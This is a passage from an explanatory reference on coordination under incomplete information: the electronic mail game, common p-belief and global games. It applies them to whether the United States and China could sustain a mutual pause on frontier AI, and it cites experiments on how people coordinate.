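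Epsilon-common knowledge and eventual common knowledge solve the timing problem but not the problem of missing messages. Halpern and Moses prove that if either kind would not arise without any messages, it cannot arise over a channel that might lose them, even when every message gets through. When evidence can go missing, the useful substitute is common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with belief held with probability at least p.

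### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, which governments almost never have. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) considers players who weigh probabilities instead and finds that doubts about messages can still prevent cooperation, even after a very long exchange.

To apply the game to a pause, suppose that frontier AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that only Washington finds out which. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the running example. If it is harmless, racing carries no risk of catastrophe and gives each state a higher payoff than pausing, whatever the other does. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, for instance, its advantage is 0.4 if the rival pauses and 0.7 if the rival races. The figures in this version of the game are this reference's own calculations.

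If Washington finds that the danger is real, its computer automatically sends Beijing a warning. Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability e, here 1 per cent, so the computers send about 100 messages on average. Each government then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to pause.

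The exchange always ends in silence, so each government has to work out what the silence means. Either its last message failed, which has probability e, or the message arrived and the reply failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that its own message failed is therefore:

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e)

With a loss rate of 1 per cent, this is 50.25 per cent. A better channel does not help much, because the figure only falls towards one half as the loss rate shrinks.

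In the version of the running example with a 35 per cent chance of detection, Washington races if it finds that AI is harmless. If Beijing has received nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that AI is harmless and that Washington is racing, so it races too. If Washington has sent a warning and received no reply, there is a 50.25 per cent chance that Beijing never got the warning and is racing. Even if Beijing would certainly pause after getting the warning, Washington gains only 0.07 by pausing if the warning arrived and loses 0.26 if it did not. On average, Washington would lose about 0.10 by pausing, so it races.

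Beijing can follow this reasoning. If it has received the warning but no answer to its confirmation, there is a 50.25 per cent chance that the confirmation failed. In that case, Washington would still be waiting for a reply to its warning and would race. The numbers are the same as before, so Beijing races too. The same argument then applies to Washington after one confirmation, to Beijing after two messages, and so on without end. After 100 messages, both governments know that the danger is real, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens more layers. They still race, although both would be better off pausing.

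With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the argument stops at its second step.

| Detection chance | Gain from pausing if the rival pauses | Loss from pausing if the rival races | Average result of pausing after an unanswered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.07 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

When Washington's warning goes unanswered, Washington still expects to gain by pausing, provided that Beijing pauses whenever it gets the warning. Beijing is willing to do so, because a warning proves that Washington knows of the danger and will pause. It is therefore an equilibrium for each government to pause if it knows that the danger is real, as long as more than half of messages arrive. Racing regardless of the messages is also an equilibrium, so the governments could still fail to pause, but the missing layers of knowledge no longer force them to race.

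The paradox therefore depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone. In Rubinstein's game, that loss is larger than the gain when both cooperate, as in the 35 per cent version here. His result is a reason to worry about pauses that are barely worth keeping, but it does not apply to every coordination game.

### Replies to the paradox

Even in the 35 per cent version, the pause fails partly because the computers reply automatically. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let the players choose whether to send messages and make them pay for each one. The game then has several equilibria. In one, the players send only one message and coordinate whenever it arrives. In others, they exchange longer strings of messages or ignore messages altogether. Ignoring messages fails a test of evolutionary stability, meaning that the habit would not survive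 in a population where a few players started doing something else.

Suppose Washington sends one warning and neither government expects a reply. Washington is 99 per cent sure that Beijing has the warning, so pausing is worth 0.99 × 0.07 − 0.01 × 0.26 = 0.067 more than racing. Beijing pauses if the warning arrives. A single message thus sustains a pause that 100 automatic confirmations could not, because a government takes silence as a sign that its message may have been lost only if it was expecting a reply.

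Governments might not settle on the single-message equilibrium, and officials who had sent such an important warning would probably want a reply. *Faulty Communication* also finds that Rubinstein's result is more robust than it looks. It holds when messages follow a more realistic timetable, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. It may also hold when players choose whether to communicate. The result for more than two players matters for a pause among many countries, because a series of two-sided meetings could leave gaps in common knowledge that one meeting of all the parties would not.

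Another reply is that people may be unable to follow Rubinstein's argument far enough. It may need dozens of layers of beliefs about beliefs, and *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) cites research showing that adults can reliably keep track of about four.

Suppose Beijing does no strategic reasoning and pauses once it knows of the danger. If Washington expects this, it races when its warning goes unanswered but pauses after a single confirmation, which proves that Beijing knows. If Beijing instead reasons one step further and expects Washington to behave this way, it waits for one more message before pausing. Each extra step of reasoning adds at most one message to a government's wait. As long as both governments reason only a limited number of steps, a long enough exchange will lead them to pause. Governments employ analysts to think further ahead than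 most people would, so their limit may be higher, and suspicious analysts may assume that the other side's limit is higher still.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017) and argues that even a perfectly careful reasoner could sensibly act without common knowledge. He imagines two generals telling their queen that they were not ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. A general who has just received a fourth message might accept that some layers of knowledge are missing but still conclude that the other general, who has received three, will surely attack, as "any sensible person" would.

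The usual proof that the generals cannot attack without common belief that both will attack depends on another assumption, that they have common belief in each other's rationality. A rational general here attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman shows that if the shared belief in rationality stops after any finite number of layers, however large, the generals can attack without common belief that both will. The same change allows players to coordinate in the electronic mail game. Common belief in rationality is a strong assumption, because people can be rational without being sure that others are, let alone that others are sure of it. Game theorists make it mainly to keep their models tractable.

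In the 35 per cent version, we can calculate how much doubt about the rival's reasoning would make pausing reasonable. Suppose Washington's latest message has gone unanswered and Beijing will pause if it received it. Washington should then pause too if it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that Beijing will pause even if the message was lost. That is implausible if the message was the first warning, because without it Beijing would have no reason to think AI dangerous. After ten rounds of confirmation it is easy to believe, since few governments would abandon a pause because an eleventh confirmation had not arrived. Lederman's argument makes pausing reasonable but does not make it likely, and a government that expects the worst of its rival may put the chance well below 58 per cent.

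### How people behave when knowledge is only shared

If Rubinstein's argument described ordinary behaviour, people would refuse to take risks on each other at any finite level of shared knowledge. The psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

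Pairs of participants played a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with the other, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more, but only if hot dog prices were high and both players chose it. The researchers paid participants according to the results and varied how much each player knew about what the other knew.

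The table shows the four arrangements from the baker's side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes them. The rates are rounded figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), with a single rate for both kinds of shared knowledge.

| How the news of the price reaches the players | Players who tried to work together |
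|---|---|
| A messenger tells the baker, who does not know whether the butcher has heard | About 15% |
| The messenger tells both, but the butcher does not know that the baker has heard | About 50% |
| The messenger tells both, and the butcher knows that the baker has heard, but not that the baker knows this | About 50% |
| A loudspeaker announces it to everyone | About 85% |

In a 2016 lecture, Pinker gave slightly different figures of about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent. In both sets, people are more willing to take a risk than Rubinstein's players, and a public announcement makes them much more willing.

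Many of those who took the risk with only shared knowledge were probably making a mistake. In the second arrangement, the baker knows that the butcher has heard the price, but the butcher doesn't know whether the baker has. Only about 15 per cent of players in the butcher's position tried to work together. If butchers in this arrangement behaved the same way, about half of the bakers were relying on a partner who usually wouldn't cooperate.

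A loudspeaker may work so well because people treat public events as a shortcut to inferring common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of two people witnessing an event, such as a coffee spill. They asked whether it was justified to attribute to the witnesses a belief about each other's beliefs nested 18 layers deep, which nobody could hold in mind. When the witnesses had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants said yes. When each had seen it from a hiding place, with no way of knowing the other was there, 17.5 per cent still said yes.

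Bolander and colleagues measured the effects of this kind of overconfidence. In their game, two coworkers arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They do slightly better if both go to the canteen than if both go to their offices, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. If they choose different places, both receive a heavy penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that the other will arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that the other will arrive at 8:50 and have that worry, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the earliest arrival time. They can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

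Hardly anyone played that way. The researchers recruited 680 people online, gave each pair up to ten rounds and deducted penalties from a starting bonus of $10. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each. The average player kept $2.36, and more than half lost the whole bonus. Most players went to the canteen if they arrived before about 8:50, and those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that their colleague would do the same. In follow-up questions and interviews, players claimed to have common knowledge when they had only a few layers of shared knowledge.

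Limited reasoning therefore leads people to cooperate where Rubinstein's players would not, but it also leads some of them to cooperate alone. Training seems to reduce this danger without removing it. Of 80 students on a university course about AI and multi-agent systems, only 17.5 per cent lost everything when they played up to 30 rounds with an imaginary $30. Yet the students were even surer than the online players that their partners would go to the canteen when they arrived early.

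## How much shared confidence is enough?

In the experiments, many people cooperated without being sure their partners would, and some ended up cooperating alone. A government deciding whether to take the same risk has to weigh what it would gain if its rival also paused against what it would lose if its rival raced.

### Required confidence

Let G be what a state gains by pausing instead of racing when its rival pauses. Let L be what it loses by pausing instead of racing when its rival races. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth qG − (1 − q)L more than racing. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when:

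q ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the state's required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which the state does best by pausing. The table gives the results for the running example. These figures, and later ones that use the same payoffs, are this reference's own calculations.

| Detection chance | G | L | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
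| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |

With a 35 per cent chance of detection, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is nearly four times as likely to pause as to race. At 50 per cent, it can pause even if it thinks its rival is twice as likely to race as to pause. At the 32 per cent threshold that Gan calculates for deterring a secret advance, G is zero, so a state would have to be certain that its rival will pause.

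The required confidence depends only on the ratio of L, the loss from pausing alone, to G, the gain from pausing together. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the required confidence unchanged, so higher stakes lower it only if they raise G by a larger proportion than L.

A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats pausing and racing as equally likely, should pause if its required confidence is below 50 per cent. Game theorists call the best action for such a player "risk-dominant". In the running example, pausing is risk-dominant when the chance of detection is 50 per cent, but racing is when the chance is 35 per cent. Both states prefer a mutual pause in either case.

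Two states may need different amounts of confidence. According to *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995), pausing is then risk-dominant if the two amounts add up to less than 100 per cent. A wary American government that needed 60 per cent and a Chinese government that needed 30 per cent would meet this condition.

The related term "p-dominance" covers any level of confidence. A pair of choices is p-dominant if each is best for a player who gives probability at least p to the other player making theirs. Both pausing is 0.33-dominant at a 50 per cent chance of detection and 0.79-dominant at 35 per cent. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, because each choice is best for a player who is certain of the other's. The smallest p for which an equilibrium is p-dominant measures how much trust it needs, and here that equals the required confidence.

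### Common p-belief

A workable standard for a pause has to cover beliefs about beliefs, as common knowledge does, without requiring certainty. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed common p-belief. A government "p-believes" a fact if it gives the fact probability at least p. The fact is common p-belief if both governments p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

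Monderer and Samet found a way to identify common p-belief without checking an endless list. They call an event "p-evident" if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone p-believe the fact. Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, describe p-evident events as "almost public". These events play the same role as the public events in Lewis's account of common knowledge, but allow for doubt.

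The following small example uses invented probabilities. Both governments know that Washington has the payoffs of the running example, so Washington would keep a pause if it were confident enough that Beijing would too. Beijing either has the same payoffs or is set on racing whatever Washington does. If it is set on racing, American satellites always detect suspicious construction, but innocent construction sometimes looks suspicious too. Beijing knows its own intentions but not what the satellites have detected.

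| Situation | Probability | Beijing | American satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden race | 5% | Set on racing | Suspicious |
| False alarm | 15% | Willing to pause | Suspicious |
| All clear | 80% | Willing to pause | Not suspicious |

Even in the all-clear situation, Beijing's willingness to pause is not common knowledge, because Beijing cannot rule out a false alarm, in which Washington could not rule out a hidden race. But whenever the situation is all clear, Washington is certain that it is, and Beijing, knowing its own willingness, gives the all-clear situation a probability of 80/95, or 84 per cent. The all-clear situation is therefore 0.84-evident, and whenever it occurs, Beijing's willingness is common 0.84-belief.

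### When common p-belief can sustain a pause

Monderer and Samet's main result is that players can coordinate on an equilibrium wherever it is common p-belief that they are playing the game, if p is high enough. Their theorem covers values of p close to 1, but Kajii and Morris use the same idea to show that p only has to reach the required confidence.

The satellite example contains most of the proof. Suppose the chance of detection is 35 per cent, so each government needs to be 79 per cent confident that the other is pausing. Washington plans to pause if the pictures show nothing suspicious, and Beijing plans to pause if it is willing. When the pictures show nothing suspicious, Washington is certain that Beijing is pausing, and Beijing is 84 per cent sure that Washington is, so neither can do better by racing. When the pictures are suspicious, Washington thinks there is only a 75 per cent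 chance that Beijing is willing, so it races. The pause holds 80 per cent of the time.

If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the required confidence falls to 33 per cent. Washington can now pause even when the pictures are suspicious, and the pause holds whenever Beijing is willing, which is 95 per cent of the time. In both cases, each government only has to compare one probability with one threshold, without working through layers of beliefs.

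Beijing pauses alone in a false alarm when the required confidence is 79 per cent, and Washington pauses alone in a hidden race when it is 33 per cent. Governments that settle for common p-belief accept some risk that only one of them will pause, and the required confidence measures how much of that risk they can tolerate.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that governments cannot manage with less than common p-belief in games like this one, if a player whose payoffs differ will always race. A rational player who expects the other to be rational, expects the other to expect it, and so on, will pause only if it is confident enough that the facts are common p-belief at the required level of confidence. This result assumes the endless shared belief in rationality that Lederman questioned, so real governments might sometimes manage with less. Common p-belief also doesn't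 guarantee a pause, because both governments racing remains an equilibrium however strong that belief is.

### The facts a pause depends on

In the satellite example, only Beijing's willingness was in doubt. A real pause depends on at least four facts.

A government that thinks frontier AI is harmless has little reason to give up its benefits. Washington therefore needs to be confident that Beijing takes the danger from AI seriously, and that Beijing thinks Washington does too.

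If two governments understand a limit differently, one can exceed it in good faith and appear to the other to be cheating. This could easily happen with the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026.

Monitoring deters a government from cheating only if that government believes the monitoring works. If Chinese officials think they can evade American satellites and inspectors, American officials' trust in those systems is not enough to deter them.

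**The rival's intention.** A government might agree about the danger, the limit and the monitoring and still be set on racing, perhaps because its leader values winning enormously. The two governments therefore have to share a conditional intention, under which each would pause if it were confident enough that the other would.

The required confidence applies to all four facts together. If a government is 95 per cent sure of each fact, and its doubts are independent, it is 81 per cent sure of all four, which is just enough when the required confidence is 79 per cent. If it is 94 per cent sure of each, its confidence in all four falls to 78 per cent and it should race. When the required confidence is 33 per cent, being 76 per cent sure of each fact is enough.

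### Why many layers of confidence may not be enough

The same problem can arise with layers of belief. Suppose officials test whether both governments trust the monitoring by checking that Washington is confident it works, that Washington is confident Beijing is confident it works, that Washington is confident Beijing is confident Washington is confident it works, and so on. They then do the same starting from Beijing. Morris calls a fact that passes every check "iterated p-belief" and warns that it may still not be common p-belief.

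One of his examples, retold here for a pause, uses a threshold of 60 per cent. Beijing thinks the monitoring probably works and considers three possibilities equally likely:

- Washington trusts the monitoring and is sure that Beijing does too.
- Washington trusts the monitoring but thinks there is only an even chance that Beijing does.
- Washington has found out that the monitoring is faulty, but is sure that Beijing trusts it.

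In a hypothetical case, Beijing is 67 per cent sure that Washington trusts the monitoring, and 67 per cent sure that Washington is confident Beijing trusts it too. If Washington does trust the monitoring, every further level of belief about the other side's beliefs also exceeds 60 per cent. But Washington will pause only if it both trusts the monitoring and thinks Beijing does, and Beijing sees only a 33 per cent chance that both are true. Beijing should therefore race, and so should Washington if it can work this out.

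Morris proves that a fact can have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing every separate check at the 99.9 per cent level and yet never be common p-belief at even 50.1 per cent. However, to produce a gap that large, his general construction would need a number of possible situations more than 13,000 digits long. He also shows that at least nine are necessary, and the true minimum could be anywhere in between. His result gives no reason to think that gaps this large are typical.

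Morris finds it striking that better intelligence can also destroy common p-belief. In the satellite example with a required confidence of 79 per cent, this can happen if Beijing gains spies who sometimes discover that the American pictures show nothing suspicious. Washington knows that such spies exist but not when they succeed. The all-clear situation, which had a probability of 80 per cent, then splits into one with a probability of 50 per cent, in which the spies learn nothing, and one with a probability of 30 per cent, in which they succeed.

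When the pictures are suspicious, Washington races, as before. If Beijing is willing but has heard nothing from its spies, it now has more reason to suspect a false alarm, so the probability it gives to the pictures showing nothing suspicious falls from 84 per cent to 77 per cent (50/65), and it races. When the pictures show nothing suspicious, Washington is certain that Beijing is willing, but it thinks there is a 62.5 per cent chance that Beijing has heard nothing and is racing, so it races too. Beijing can predict this, so it races even when its spies bring good news.

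The spies never report anything alarming, yet a pause that used to hold 80 per cent of the time now never holds. If the required confidence were 33 per cent, the spies would do no harm, because Washington would pause even if it saw suspicious pictures, and the pause would still hold whenever Beijing was willing.

### Why one half is the dividing line

Below one half, doubt can spread only so far. Let E be a fact, such as "both governments are willing to pause", and let P(E) be its probability before either government receives any private information. Kajii and Morris prove that, for two players with the same p below one half, the chance that E is common p-belief is at least:

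1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1 − p) / (1 − 2p)

If P(E) is 95 per cent and p is one third, this is 1 − 0.05 × 2, or 90 per cent. The guarantee holds however complicated the governments' information is and however they got it, even if some messages were lost.

The reasoning starts with the 5 per cent of cases in which E is false. Washington may be unable to distinguish these from some cases in which E is true. When p is one third, Washington loses its p-belief only if the false cases are more than twice as likely as the true ones it confuses with them. The 5 percentage points of false cases can therefore remove its p-belief in at most 2.5 points of true ones. Beijing may confuse those 2.5 points with other cases and lose its p-belief in at most 1.25 points of them, and so on. Together with the original false cases, the total is at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, or 10 percentage points.

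In general, each step can spoil up to p / (1 − p) times as much as the one before. When p is one half, each step can spoil as much as the last, so the damage can eventually reach every case. When p is 79 per cent, each step can spoil up to about 3.7 times as much, so the damage can grow. In the spies example, the 5 per cent chance of a hidden race spoiled the 15 per cent of false alarms, which spoiled the 50 per cent in which the spies learned nothing, which spoiled the remaining 30 per cent. The electronic mail game works the same way, except that each step is about the same size as the last and the chain is much longer.

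The table shows how the guarantee weakens as required confidence approaches one half.

| Required confidence | Guaranteed chance of common p-belief if P(E) is 95% | If P(E) is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 85% | 97% |
| 45% | 72.5% | 94.5% |
| 49% | None | 74.5% |
| 50% or more | None | None |

Kajii and Morris show that when the required confidence is one half or more, a fact can have any probability short of certainty and still, under some pattern of information, never be common p-belief. Some pauses that require high confidence can work, as the satellite example without the spies did at 79 per cent. But that example depended on exactly who could see what, and two governments would rarely know each other's intelligence well enough to be sure they were in such a case. If the required confidence is below one half, they don't need to know this and can ask only whether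 the facts are likely enough.

If the two states require different levels of confidence, those levels must again add up to less than 100 per cent. For instance, if Washington needs 50 per cent and Beijing one third, a fact that is 95 per cent likely is common p-belief at those levels at least 80 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also requires that E be made up of parts that each government can check for itself. "Both governments are willing to pause" meets this condition if each government knows whether it is willing, but "the monitoring works" does not, because neither government can be sure of it. For facts like that, Kajii and Morris prove a weaker bound, which with the same numbers guarantees only 70 per cent instead of 90.

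### More than two parties

If a single holdout can spoil a pause, each party needs to be confident that all the others will keep to it. A state that is 90 per cent sure that each of four rivals will comply, and thinks they will decide independently, is only 66 per cent sure that all four will.

The guarantee also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of parties grows. Kajii and Morris require that the parties' required confidences add up to less than 100 per cent, however many parties there are. With n similar states, each must therefore be willing to pause at a confidence below 1/n, which is a third for three states and a fifth for five. Doubt spreads faster with more parties because each can drop out over doubts about any of the others. Each step can now spoil (n − 1)p / (1 − p) times as much as the one before, which stays below 1 only if p is below 1/n. If the required confidence is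 30 per cent and the facts are 95 per cent likely, the guaranteed chance of common p-belief is 91 per cent for two states and 65 per cent for three, and there is no guarantee for four.

A pause that can tolerate a holdout is easier to sustain. Kajii and Morris's survey describes a result for games in which each player cares only about how many others pause, and pausing becomes more attractive as more of them do. In these games, the choice that survives small doubts is the best one for a player who thinks every possible number of pausing rivals is equally likely.

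Suppose five states each gain 0.4 by pausing if enough others pause and lose 0.2 if too few do, as in the running example with a 50 per cent chance of detection. Suppose also that each state considers any number of other states pausing, from zero to four, equally likely. If all four others are needed, the chance of success is one in five and pausing loses 0.08 on average, so racing is the choice that is robust to small doubts. If three are enough, the chance is two in five and pausing gains 0.04 on average, so pausing becomes the robust choice.

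### What if the governments start from different assumptions?

The Kajii–Morris guarantee also assumes that the players have a "common prior", meaning that they would agree on every probability if they had the same information. That is a strong assumption for the United States and China, whose officials have different experiences with treaties, technology and each other.

Open disagreement would be evidence against a common prior. Morris extends a result of Monderer and Samet to show that if two people have a common prior, and their estimates of a probability are common p-belief between them, the estimates can differ by at most 2(1 − p). When p is 0.95, that is 10 percentage points. If one government sincerely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other put it at 30, and both figures were common 0.95-belief, the two governments could not have a common prior.

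Without one, even setting the required confidence very low offers no protection. Kajii and Morris describe a case in which both players can give a fact a probability of 99 per cent, yet it is never common p-belief for any p above 1 per cent. In their example, whenever a player cannot tell two situations apart, it is 99 per cent sure that it is in the one where the other player has more reason for doubt. The example is extreme, but rivals often think in a similar way. Two governments could each be almost sure that the other was willing to pause, and still race because each thought the other was too suspicious to go through with it.

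Monderer and Samet's result survives this objection because it holds even if the players have different priors, as Oyama (2018) notes in *Review on Common Beliefs*. Each government has to reach its own required confidence by its own estimates, whether or not the other would calculate the same figure.

In the original satellite example, suppose Beijing puts the probability of a false alarm at 30 per cent, while Washington puts it at 15. A willing Beijing is then only 68 per cent sure that Washington has seen nothing suspicious. The pause fails if it requires 79 per cent confidence, even if Washington's estimate is correct, but survives if it requires 33 per cent. Governments with different priors therefore cannot assume that they share enough confidence in a fact just because it is likely. They need an event that each, by its own estimates, can be confident the other has seen and understood.

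## What happens when each state judges the danger privately, and what do public signals change?

In most of the examples so far, both governments knew exactly what they stood to gain and lose. In practice, each would judge the danger from its own tests, intelligence and advisers, and see little of the other's evidence. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), researchers at the British policy institute Chatham House, point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. American and Chinese officials depend on different companies, so even two careful governments could reach slightly different estimates without knowing each other's, and very small differences can decide whether they pause.

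### A pause game with private estimates

A "global game" is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the stakes. The economists Carlsson and van Damme (1993) developed the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, and Morris and Shin (2000) work through a simple example in *Global Games*, in which two players decide whether to invest. Retold for a pause, the gain from pausing instead of racing is:

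x − 1 + a

Here x measures how dangerous frontier AI is, and a equals 1 if the rival pauses and 0 if it races. A state that pauses gains x if its rival also pauses, and x − 1 if its rival races.

| Danger (x) | What a state does if it knows x |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Races, whatever the rival does |
| Between 0 and 1 | Pauses if the rival pauses, races if the rival races |
| Above 1 | Pauses, whatever the rival does |

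In the middle range, a state's required confidence is 1 − x, which falls as the danger rises. The running example corresponds to an x of 0.67 when the chance of detection is 50 per cent and 0.21 when it is 35 per cent. These figures, and the others derived from this game below, are this reference's own calculations.

If x is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both governments to pause, and also for both to race. Suppose instead that each government's only information about the danger is its own estimate of x, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1.

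A government whose estimate is below 0 races. One whose estimate is 0.1 would pause only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that its rival would too. But there is a 24 per cent chance that the rival's estimate is below 0, so the government can be at most 76 per cent sure that the rival will pause, and it races as well. The same calculation rules out pausing at every estimate up to about 0.15.

Both governments can work this out, so each knows that the other will race at any estimate below 0.15. A government with an estimate of 0.2 then has too much doubt that its rival will pause, so it races too. Similar reasoning spreads pausing downward from high estimates. A government with an estimate above 1 pauses regardless of what its rival does. One with an estimate of 0.9 needs to be only 10 per cent confident that its rival will pause, and there is a 24 per cent chance that the rival's estimate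 is above 1, so it also pauses.

| Round of reasoning | Governments race if their estimate is below | Governments pause if their estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two ranges meet at a cutoff of one half. A government whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival will pause, which is exactly the confidence it needs to pause too. Each government therefore chooses the risk-dominant action.

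More accurate estimates do not help. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in games with two players and two choices, players who reason this way must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. Suppose the true danger is 0.4 and each government's estimate has a typical error of 0.001. Both governments can be almost certain that a mutual pause would leave them better off, yet they race. Morris and Shin note that van Damme linked this effect of a "grain of doubt" to Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attacks.

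The experiments with coworkers showed that people rarely reason through many rounds, but they may not have to. Morris and Shin point out that a player who treats the rival's choice as a coin toss reaches the same cutoff.

The argument requires some possible level of danger at which a state would pause alone. Several of the models described earlier have no such level. In the RAND model, a state is always better off joining a race, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model with delayed information, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger. If these models are right, racing still spreads upward from 0, but pausing cannot spread downward because no level of danger would make a state pause alone. The governments would race at estimates below one half, and above it they might pause or race. Private judgement would then prevent some pauses without making any more likely.

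### How a public report can make a pause possible again

Suppose both governments also read the same scientific report on the danger, and each knows that the other has read it. Let σ be the typical error of a government's own estimate and τ the typical error of the report. Morris and Shin show that the game has a single equilibrium, whatever the report's estimate, if:

(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

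The right-hand side is about 6.28. The table gives one case on each side of it.

| Error of private estimates (σ) | Error of public report (τ) | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 | One equilibrium |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 66.7 | Several equilibria for some reports |

With private errors of 0.1, the game changes once the public report's error falls to about 0.17. A public report can therefore have this effect even if it is much less accurate than each government's private information.

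In the second case, the report is as accurate as a government's own estimate, so the government averages the two. Suppose the report's estimate is 0.5 and the government's own is 0.3, for an average of 0.4. The rival has read the same report, so there is a 79 per cent chance that its average is higher than 0.4. The further a government's average falls below the report's estimate, the surer the government is that its rival's average is higher. Doubts that begin near 0 and confidence that begins near 1 can no longer spread to the middle of the range.

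As a result, when the report's estimate is between about 0.25 and 0.75, both governments pause at almost any average between 0 and 1 in one equilibrium and race at almost any average in that range in another. When the estimate is lower, they race unless their averages are close to 1, and when it is higher, they pause unless their averages are close to 0.

An accurate public report thus makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. If the danger is 0.4, precise private estimates alone would lead both governments to race, and the report gives them a chance to pause. If the danger is 0.6, private estimates alone would lead both to pause, and the report makes racing possible again. Publicity is therefore most valuable for pauses that need more than 50 per cent confidence. It could do harm for easier pauses, but only if a state would pause alone at some level of danger. Otherwise, joint racing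 was already an equilibrium and the report adds no new risk.

When there are several equilibria, an event unrelated to the danger, which economists call a "sunspot", could settle which one occurs. According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, such public signals can affect the outcome only if the game without them has more than one equilibrium. A summit date or an anniversary could give two governments an occasion to stop together, but not if their private doubts had already ruled out a pause.

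### Why governments would overreact to a public report

Even with only one equilibrium, a public report can influence governments far more than its accuracy warrants. In the first case above, the report is less accurate than a government's own estimate and receives only a fifth of the weight in the government's combined estimate. The table shows how high a government's own estimate must be for it to pause. The middle column treats the report only as evidence about the danger, keeping the combined estimate at one half. The last column adds what the report reveals about the rival.

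| Danger according to the report | Own estimate needed, treating the report only as evidence | Own estimate needed, considering the rival too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

A public report that puts the danger at 0.7 raises a government's own estimate a little. The government also knows that its rival has read the same warning and knows that both have read it. Both become willing to pause, even if their own tests show little danger. A reassuring report has the opposite effect. If it puts the danger at 0.3, a government whose own tests put the danger at 0.9 will race because it expects its rival to.

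Morris and Shin call the size of this extra influence the "publicity multiplier". In this example, it is about 15 for small changes around a report of 0.5. The multiplier is largest just before the game starts to have several equilibria, so publicity matters most when the outcome is close to becoming hard to predict.

Morris and Shin cite evidence from financial markets, which seem to overreact to central bank announcements, even those that state the obvious. They also note that briefings on conference calls with hundreds of participants move markets more than separate briefings with the same information, because everyone on the call learns what the others have heard. The same reasoning suggests that AI scientists who want to influence two governments should brief them together.

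They also describe a 1998 study by Michael Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay more per viewer for this audience than for smaller ones. Chwe attributes this to viewers learning that everyone else has seen the advertisement too, which matters for products people want only if others have them. The data supported this, since the advertisers paying the premium sold goods such as computers and beer, which people choose partly because others do, and not goods such as batteries. This evidence is indirect and concerns consumers, but it shows that businesses will pay for shared awareness as well as for attention.

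### What happens in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared public and private information directly in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Their earlier discussion paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 people, mostly students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

Participants made 160 choices between a safe payment and a risky one. The safe payment was 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky choice paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, but only if enough people made it. A higher Y required fewer people. In most sessions, a Y of 40 required at least 10 people and a Y of 60 required at least 5. Everyone saw the true Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw only a private number within 10 of it.

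Like pausing, the risky choice is worthwhile only if enough others make it too. Whenever Y was above the safe payment, the group would have earned the most if everyone had taken the risk. The table shows the average Y at which groups began to succeed in the sessions that used these numbers and first-time participants.

| Safe payment | Global game prediction with private information | Observed with private information | Observed with public information |
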